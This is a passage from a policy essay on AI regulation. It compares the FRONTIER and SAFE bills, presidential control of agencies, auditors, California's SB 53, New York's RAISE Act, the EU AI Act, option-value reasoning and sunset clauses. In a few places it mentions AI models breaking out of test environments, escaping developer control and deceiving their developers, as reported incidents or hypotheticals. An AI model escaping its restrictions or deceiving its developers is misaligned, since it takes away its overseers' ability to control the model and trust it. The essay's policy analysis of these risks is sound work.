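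The SAFE draft looks strongest on expertise, because government staff would see models being built and would learn from the work. The July FRONTIER Act allows expert panels on particular risks, but they could only advise on the auditors' licences. All the proposals would grant much more authority than Breyer's group would have had, since each would let the government stop a company from releasing a product, while Breyer's officials would mainly have directed other officials.

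Like other executive departments, the Commerce Department would have to justify its major rules to OIRA, whatever the bills require. A rule applying the SAFE draft's limits on capability growth would face the same difficulty as the $1 billion rule discussed earlier.

### What the president controls

A regulator inside the Commerce Department answers to a secretary whom the president can dismiss for any reason. Congress could once give regulators more independence. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. Congress gave other regulators a similar structure, with several commissioners serving fixed terms. In 2020 the Court ruled that Congress could not give the same protection from dismissal to a single director who heads an agency with significant executive power. An independent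 AI agency would therefore have needed a commission at its head.

*Trump v. Slaughter* called the commissions' legal protection into question. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without alleging misconduct. A lower court ordered the commission to reinstate her, but in September the Supreme Court let Trump keep her out of office while it considered whether to overrule the 1935 decision. A fixed term offers little protection if a commissioner cannot serve while the courts decide the case. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a member of the NRC, the agency that weighed the case for reactor filters. The 2026 proposals avoid the legal question because none of them relies on a protected commission.

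In February 2025, Trump also ordered independent agencies to send significant rules to OIRA for White House review, as ordinary departments already did. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's decisions on interest rates. Kuran and Sunstein had wanted a stronger OIRA, so the order partly matched their proposal. But they wanted its experts to resist pressure, and a White House office cannot easily resist pressure from the president. Its reviewers can block a rule by repeatedly asking for more evidence if the president thinks the danger of AI is a hoax, or approve it with little scrutiny if the president is frightened.

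Congress could still fund a regulator outside the yearly budget process. In 2024 the Supreme Court upheld the funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But for an AI regulator under a cabinet secretary, such funding would remove one of Congress's main means of control without reducing the president's control, so it would make sense only alongside other checks.

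The July FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to send Congress each emergency order within three days, publish final orders and give written reasons. Judges can overturn a final order that is arbitrary. These rules make it harder for a president to halt a rival's product on a pretext. They do much less to stop a president from ignoring a danger, because nobody can appeal the Secretary's failure to issue an order. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the Secretary to respond. Requiring the Secretary to give the congressional committees written reasons for refusing to act would fill this gap with little extra work.

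### A task force and two foreign models

Trump announced a presidential task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, in October 2026. Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the task force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. The equivalent duty in the July FRONTIER Act could take effect a year and a half or more after enactment, because officials would first have to write rules and license an auditor.

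A task force can act far faster than a statutory regulator, and it can bring several departments together, which none of the bills does well. But it has no insulation from the president, who can widen its work after a week of alarming news or close it when coverage fades. Companies that expect it to close have less reason to make lasting changes in response.

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost the opposite strengths. The government set it up in 2023, under an earlier name, inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its technical staff test models from the leading companies, but no law obliges a company to give them access or to hold back a model that worries them. The staff therefore don't have to make regulatory decisions under political pressure, and companies may share more with a research partner than with a regulator. If a company stopped cooperating, however,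 the institute could run only the tests that anyone outside the company can run.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, the power both to test general-purpose models and to enforce the rules on them. From August 2026 the Commission can demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, restrict a model or take it off the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

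The act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts, who can formally alert the AI Office about a model. Such a channel might have helped Yukinobu Okamura warn Japan's regulator about the Jogan tsunami. One ground for an alert is a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. That wording will discourage vague alarms, but it fits a dangerous capability found in a test better than a scenario nobody has observed. The panel can also send alerts about models that meet the act's definition of systemic risk, which gives the experts slightly more latitude.

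Like the American proposals, the AI Office deals with one technology and does not rank AI against other dangers.

### Learning from the companies

Any AI regulator would depend on companies for most of its information. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups welcomed the leading companies' voluntary promises of openness but said that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Senator Schiff had earlier written in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he liked the idea of truly independent monitors inside AI companies but wanted a law requiring every company to accept them.

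Under the July bill, one example of such a law, a licensed organisation could ask a company for access to unredacted documents, staff and computer systems. The company could impose only narrow security rules to protect its secrets, and the organisation would have to describe any serious limit on its access. At least every six months, the organisation would send its report to the company and the regulator at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft before the government saw it.

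The company would publish the report within 30 days but could remove trade secrets, details of its security and anything that might endanger the public. It would have to say what kind of material it removed and why, and federal or state law officers could ask the Under Secretary to review a cut that seemed too broad. People could not use freedom of information law to obtain the full report from the government. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a nerve agent would be dangerous. But Japan's secret tsunami evaluations are a reason to also give the full report to a few independent scientists, bound by confidentiality, instead of relying on the regulator alone.

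Large developers would also send the government a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Whether this covered a rough trial calculation like TEPCO's would depend on the meaning of "assessment", which a company's lawyers would have good reason to read narrowly.

Employees are another source of information. Under the July bill, any member of the public, presumably including a developer's employees, could report an incident in confidence. But the Under Secretary would have to read developers' reports and could ignore the rest. The bill also does not stop a company from dismissing an employee who reports an incident. A worried engineer might still decide that posting on X would get more attention, and Kuran and Sunstein hoped to make that kind of public warning less necessary.

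The hired auditors have mixed incentives, because a company can choose among them and will naturally prefer one that is quick and agreeable. Before the 2008 crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many of the highest ratings proved worthless. The July bill tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to show that they are independent of the AI industry and having Congress's audit office report every year on whether they still are. An auditor would also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the company failed to make.

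That last rule gives auditors a reason to list every fault they can imagine, so that they have a record to point to later. Their reports might contain 200 warnings each, and officials would struggle to find the serious one. The bill also protects auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they committed wilful misconduct, so a careless auditor would risk little more than losing its licence.

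The SAFE draft's government evaluators would have no client to please, but they might still grow close to the company staff they worked beside every day, and some would hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies, as Breyer wanted to rotate civil servants between agencies, would make such closeness less likely and teach them more.

### Born in alarm

The sponsors say openly that recent events prompted their proposals. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and Beyer mentioned recent incidents and a "growing chorus of warnings". Trahan wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases.

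The proposals also grew stricter over the year. The July bill left release decisions mostly to companies and barred states from adding certain duties. By December, Congress had seen proposals for licences, federal standards and limits on the growth of capabilities. None of the three latest texts would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this last change a "remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

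An availability cascade would look like this, but so would a reasonable response to bad news. Incidents in which models escape their restrictions are evidence about whether companies can control them. Coxon's post added much less evidence, because it reported what people in the industry believed. The letter ARI published cited both kinds of evidence, a summer of AI incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and concluded that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The incidents are better evidence of a serious problem than of a risk of extinction.

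If this was a scare, Congress did not act on it quickly. Most of the airport security measures that followed the TWA crash became law within about three months. Almost three months after Coxon's post, none of these proposals had passed, even though Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had pressed for a vote on their own AI bill within days, as Solender reported. The ordinary obstacles to passing a law had provided much of the delay that Kuran and Sunstein wanted.

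The greater danger of overreach is in what officials could do later. Suppose a law lets them limit how fast capabilities grow, and a harmless but frightening incident occurs. They might impose a strict limit within days. Removing it would take courage, because an official who lifted it would be blamed for any accident that followed and get no thanks for letting useful research resume. The July bill's emergency orders avoid this problem by lapsing unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. A limit on capability growth could work the same way.

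The SAFE draft's timetable creates a different risk. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues object that this is far too long given the pace of AI. If the embedded evaluators are among the delayed measures, the Secretary could also halt models during that time without the staff best placed to tell which ones needed halting. Sending in the evaluators first would make the emergency power safer to use.

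### Starved or captured

A regulator can also fail because hardly anyone is paying attention. In June 2026 an executive order sought to establish CAISI, which had no funding unless Congress approved it, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Funding is easiest to get while the public is worried. If the worry fades before the first budget vote, the office may lose the staff it needs to use its powers, even if it keeps those powers.

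The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains how limited capacity would weaken one proposed framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate each model before its release but could not block it, and the developer could release the model if CAISI missed a deadline. Suppose CAISI can finish 12 evaluations a year and companies release 30 models. Then 18 models will reach the public without a completed evaluation, even though the law is still in force and nobody has broken it. Under a compulsory licensing system with the same capacity, those 18 models will have to wait for approval, and the companies will lobby hard for more staff or an easier test.

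They may well get the easier test. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. That is one journalist's reading, though many safety advocates also criticised the draft. Companies have also fought stricter rules openly. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that industry critics disliked the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its demands for data.

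Public alarm is one of the few things that can outweigh industry lobbying. A regulator that nobody outside the industry watches will hear mostly from the industry. The July FRONTIER Act looks more vulnerable to neglect than to panic, because it subjects the power to halt a model to deadlines, hearings and judges but guarantees neither money nor staff. The SAFE draft gives officials more discretion, so panic is the larger concern there. Congress could reduce both dangers by funding the evaluators for several years at a time and tying any limit on development to published test results.

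## AI rules that change with evidence or expire

A conditional rule imposes duties that begin, tighten or lapse when a stated condition is met. A limit on AI development that depended on published test results would be one example. A sunset clause is simpler and ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Both let a government act before it knows how large a danger is and correct the rule later, as long as acting early imposes little burden and the correction happens.

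### What it is worth to decide later

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new kind of AI system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, it will do $500 billion of damage the year after next unless the government has a strict rule in force by then. The rule would cost $40 billion, mostly in lost benefits, whether the government adopts it now or next year.

Doing nothing means an expected loss of $50 billion, so a government that had to settle the matter today would pay the $40 billion. But suppose it could also require testing and reporting for $1 billion, and would know by next year whether the system was dangerous. It would then need the strict rule in only one case out of ten:

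$1 billion + 10% × $40 billion = $5 billion

The cheap rule saves $35 billion by postponing the expensive decision. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

The cheap rule also makes the disputed probability matter much less. Officials only have to agree that the chance of danger is above about 1 in 460, the point at which the tests' expected benefits begin to exceed their cost. Without the cheap rule, they would have to agree on whether the chance is above 8%, because the strict rule is worthwhile only above that level. A sceptic who puts the chance of danger at 1% and a pessimist who puts it at 50% would both choose to test first.

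This depends on good tests, and for the largest catastrophes they must be very reliable before a government can safely use a cheap rule. If the tests miss a fifth of dangerous systems, the expected total rises to $14.2 billion, still far below $40 billion. But if the possible loss is $10 trillion, the same tests leave an expected total of $204 billion, and the government should impose the strict rule at once. Waiting would then be worthwhile only if the tests missed no more than about 1 dangerous system in 28.

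### When waiting destroys the option

The harm may also come before the second decision. In the earlier case with a $500 billion loss and perfect tests, if half of dangerous systems would do their damage within the first year, the cheap rule has an expected total cost of $28 billion and is still the better choice. The strict rule becomes cheaper if more than about 76% would do their damage that early.

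A government can lose the option to control who has an AI model even if nobody has been hurt yet. If a company publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them, the government can't recall the copies with a later rule.

Sunstein proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Under this principle, regulators should be willing to pay extra now to keep their choices open if a harm might be irreversible and they expect to learn more about it. The amount depends on the size of the harm, the cost of the precaution and how much they are likely to learn. Unlike maximin, the principle gives no reason to wait if nobody would learn anything by waiting.

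Almost any loss is irreversible in some sense, so the principle needs limits. Precautions can also cause irreversible harm, as Sunstein recognised, including deaths from delayed treatments. A research team that disbands may never re-form. An agency that invokes the principle should therefore say which choice it is preserving, for how long, and what it expects to learn in the meantime.

### How slowly should AI spread?

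In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. People learn about the danger by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one.

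A sector should switch once the gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

extra output per year > yearly chance of disaster × chance of getting stuck × value of what the sector would lose

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it has a 5% chance of arriving in any year, so the overall yearly chance starts at 1%. A disaster would leave half of the sectors using the new technology stuck with it. In the safest sector, getting stuck would destroy future output worth about 50 times this year's, so the expected loss is 1% × 0.5 × 50, or 25% of a year's output. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so even the safest sector should wait to adopt it.

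As years pass without a disaster, the technology improves and the fear fades. By Bayes's rule, 20 such years lower the 20% probability to about 8%, and 40 lower it to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman find that the new technology should take about 40 years to reach every sector if it improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year instead, it should take almost 60 years.

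In the model, dangerous sectors should wait longer to adopt a technology that improves faster. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a faster-improving technology does more harm if it goes wrong. The other is that when output is growing quickly, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a short delay loses little of it. The model's formula also implies that the safest sectors should start sooner with the faster technology, after about 9 years instead of 18.

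Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax would slow them down but could not change the order in which sectors adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors are free to choose whether to use the technology and high-risk sectors may not use it until a later date.

They urge caution about these results. When the damage is small compared with a sector's output, faster improvement justifies faster adoption after all. The timetable also depends on the assumption that people can learn about the danger without using the technology much.

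Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumed the opposite, that harms come to light only through use. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI system brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two years, but has a 30% chance of being harmful and doing $4 billion of damage a year. Over a single year it loses $0.2 billion on average, so it isn't worth using for that year alone. But if a year's use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then abandon it, the second year brings an average gain of $0.7 billion (70% × $1 billion). The average gain over both years is $0.5 billion, so the trial is worthwhile. If people could not abandon the system, they would lose $0.4 billion on average.

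The right assumption for AI depends on the harm. Gans was writing mainly about harms that a society can survive and study, such as misinformation and weaker cybersecurity. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, and if early signs of that risk appear only in laboratories, wider use of AI adds danger without adding much knowledge.

### A trial before full release

A regulator can combine the two ideas by first allowing limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, modelled a company that sells an AI system over two periods. The company thinks its product is safer than the rest of society does, and outsiders cannot see exactly what it believes. Harm to bystanders rises with the number of users, and a limited release, or beta test, may reveal how large that harm is.

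Taxes work badly here. If the government taxes harm after it occurs, an optimistic company expects to pay little and releases the system anyway. In theory, the government could set a tax in advance that corrected for this optimism, but it would have to ask the company what it believed, and the company would exaggerate its worries to get a lower tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend a two-stage limit on the number of users. In the first stage, the regulator permits full release if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, and otherwise caps the number of testers. In the second, it uses the results to approve the system for everyone or withdraw it. In the model, this gives the best outcome as judged by society's beliefs, even if the company could not afford to pay for all the damage it might cause.

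The two sides would also disagree about the size of the test. Suppose a million testers would certainly reveal the harm, and the chance of learning rises with the square root of the number of testers. A regulator might then choose 90,000 testers, for a 30% chance of an answer. A company that thought the information was worth twice as much relative to the cost of the test would want 360,000.

Guerreiro and colleagues mention a recent voluntary example, Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. It is a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that would produce information about the risks before wider use. Financial and vehicle regulators also run trials of this kind.

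The scheme is much less convincing for an AI catastrophe. It assumes that 90,000 users do less harm than 300 million, which is true of misinformation, but a single tester could be enough to make a weapon. A system that escapes its developer's control might do so before any outside tester sees it. If a release cannot be reversed, the second stage has no purpose. Under the model, the regulator should then allow or forbid the system at the start by comparing expected benefits with expected harm, which depends on the disputed probability of catastrophe.

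### What California, New York and the EU can update

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers of these models with over $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, review it at least once a year and explain any material change within 30 days.

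Companies therefore do most of the updating. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to change the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. Its advice is not binding, so changing a definition requires a new law.

SB 53 also provides for collecting evidence, but it defines incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds that companies must report require actual harm. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, counts even if nobody is hurt. The yearly summaries that start in 2027 could therefore leave out many near misses, the evidence legislators would most need before a disaster.

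New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). For updating the rules, the main difference is a new rulemaking office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This office, instead of the attorney general, will receive companies' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Large developers pay its costs, so it depends less on a yearly budget vote. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also directs the office to recommend changes to the law every year from 2028.

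The EU's AI Act lets officials change more by themselves. The European Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold, now 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. But Winter and Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the act fixes some basic choices. For instance, it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

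| Law | What can change | Who decides | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Companies' safety frameworks | The companies | Review at least once a year |
| SB 53 | Which models and developers the law covers | Legislature | Official advice every year, starting by January 2027 |
| RAISE Act | Statutory duties and definitions | Legislature | Official advice every year from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Computing threshold for systemic risk | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | When the technology requires it |
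| EU AI Act | List of "high-risk" uses | Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | Yearly review |

None of these provisions tightens a duty automatically when a test produces a worrying result. They schedule occasions for somebody to think again.

Many of the EU's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that these duties start when the standards and other guidance were ready. Even if the standards were still unfinished, the duties would start in December 2027 at the latest for some systems and August 2028 for others.

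This conditional rule favoured companies. The condition was whether the paperwork was ready, rather than how dangerous the systems had become. Companies help to write technical standards, so some of those that would gain from a delay could also help to cause it. The fixed final dates were a sensible protection against that. The change also needed its own legislation, which left companies unsure in early 2026 which deadline to prepare for. Firms that had already spent money on meeting the original date had reason to regret preparing early, and others may be slower to prepare next time.

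### A threshold that Anthropic expected to cross

Some AI companies have their own conditional rules, which require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain abilities. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, the company said it had met that threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allowed either basis.

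By that reasoning, a law that took effect only after proof of a dangerous ability would not yet have applied. Such proof usually comes from a model that already exists, and by then the company may be using it internally or somebody may have stolen it. Safeguards such as better security also take months to build, so a rule meant to have them ready in time has to start before the ability appears.

But a forecast is easier to skew than a test result. Anthropic applied its own policy, and if it had made a different forecast, no outsider could have shown that it was wrong. If a law attached a costly pause to the same forecast, companies would have a strong reason to predict slower progress. Officials could make the opposite mistake and overestimate progress after a week of frightening news.

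Legislators could reduce both problems by requiring stronger evidence for more burdensome duties. A forecast could be enough to require extra tests, better security and a report to the regulator, which are worth having even if the forecast is wrong. A halt to development could require a test result, or a company's failure to run the tests. An outside evaluator could make a second forecast from the same data, so that nobody relied only on the company's own forecast.

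### Radical optionality and its critics

Winter and Bullock base their strategy on option value. They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that governments will have to oversee it because it has military uses. They also think it takes years to hire experts and set up secure ways to share information. They therefore argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to write good ones later.

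Winter and Bullock want companies to report more about their models, auditors to check the reports, and the law to protect employees who warn officials about a danger, even if no company has broken the law. Governments would hire more experts than they need today and keep a reserve of private specialists for emergencies. They would also help companies protect model weights from theft, since a government cannot control a model that a rival already has. Congress would leave state AI laws in place until it had a replacement.

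Winter and Bullock prefer that agencies set definitions because statutes quickly become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. By January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million for its final training run.

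Some of their argument goes too far. They say governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount" on keeping options open, because even a 5% chance of some good effect would justify the cost a thousand times over. For a $1 billion programme, that means an expected benefit of $1 trillion, so at a 5% chance of success the programme would have to be worth $20 trillion if it worked. A database of incident reports might help only a little. Broughel's objection to arguments from vast losses applies here too.

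Supporters of what Adam Thierer calls "permissionless innovation" would leave AI mostly to existing law and voluntary standards, and they fear that an agency with new tools will find reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock answer that elected politicians can supervise the agency, and that hiring and information-gathering are hard to abuse. Their answer is fairly persuasive for a testing team but less so for a reporting duty, which an agency can expand a little every year. Winter and Bullock themselves say that regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect.

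Dean Ball wants private bodies to do at least as much governing as the state does. Winter and Bullock largely agree, but reply that government must still license those bodies and remove the bad ones.

People who favour licensing or a ban think Winter and Bullock's strategy is too slow. It would have the government regulate once it "becomes clear" that it must, and the danger of an unprecedented catastrophe may not become clear in time. Winter and Bullock also leave out broader emergency powers, because a government could use them against its critics or to punish a company. This is a serious concern, but a government with excellent information and no legal power to act on it would still have to pass a law during the emergency. The federal bills that allow temporary orders deal with this problem better, provided the orders really lapse.

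### What happens when a law expires

Sunset clauses have long been used in other fields, though the best-known cases are not a fair sample. In 1994, for example, Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it did not renew the ban when it expired in September 2004. Research on the ban's effects had been inconclusive, so the expiry date mostly shifted the burden to its supporters, who needed a new majority to keep it.

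That is a bad sign for a law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. If the law works, no catastrophe will have happened by its expiry date, and opponents will say it was never needed. Companies that dislike the law would only have to delay the renewal vote, which is easier than getting the law repealed.

At other times legislators renew a law with little thought. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep the Act's temporary powers. In the first vote, that September, members could only accept or reject the powers as a whole. They debated for 90 minutes and renewed the powers by 330 votes to 24.

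Expiry dates also encourage lobbying. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Companies had a new reason to lobby politicians before each deadline, which gave politicians a reason to keep renewing the credit only temporarily.

An expiry date is more useful when people have learned something since the last one. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in 2001, then repeatedly extended the powers. In 2013 the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. When one of those powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date forced a decision, but earlier ones had achieved little while the public did not know about the collection.

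Mandatory reviews have the same weakness. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its main air quality standards every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after campaigners sued to force a review. Texas does better by giving a permanent commission the staff to review each state agency before that agency expires, usually every 12 years. Legislators have abolished dozens of agencies this way.

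An AI law could borrow from these cases by making reporting duties permanent, so that evidence keeps arriving, and having any limit on development expire after a year or two. An independent body would publish a review several months before each expiry. If legislators then failed to vote, a testing requirement could replace the limit, so that neither side could get everything it wanted by stalling.

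### Can rules keep up?

The evaluator METR measures AI progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. If the trend holds, the growth over any period is:

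growth = 2^(months / 3.6)

| Step | Time | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2026 amendment, from introduction to signature | 2.6 months | 1.6 times |
| The same amendment, from introduction to effect | Just under 12 months | Almost 10 times |
| SB 53, from introduction to effect | Just under 12 months | Almost 10 times |
| Proposed EU postponement, August 2026 to December 2027 | 16 months | 22 times |
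| Gap between renewals of a developer's disclosure statement in New York | Up to 24 months | About 100 times |

The table gives some idea of how outdated a rule's assumptions can become while officials are revising it. But a model that handles tasks ten times as long is not ten times as dangerous, and few trends this steep last for many years.

The same formula shows how early a trigger should be. Suppose that a danger begins when models can do 270-hour tasks (an invented figure), and that companies need a year to build the safeguard against it. Task length grows about tenfold in a year, so the duty has to begin at about 27 hours. METR's report puts the best public models at up to 27 hours already, on its newer and harder tasks. A rule triggered only by the dangerous ability itself would come a year too late.

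Legislatures can act faster than people expect. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), a senator introduced New York's amendment on January 8, 2026, the Senate passed it 58 to 1 within three weeks, and the governor signed it 78 days after its introduction. Revising an existing law is easier than writing a new one, but legislators chose to wait another 280 days before the amendment takes effect. Companies may need that long to write a safety framework, but they don't need it to report an incident, so legislators could make the reporting duty take effect within weeks.
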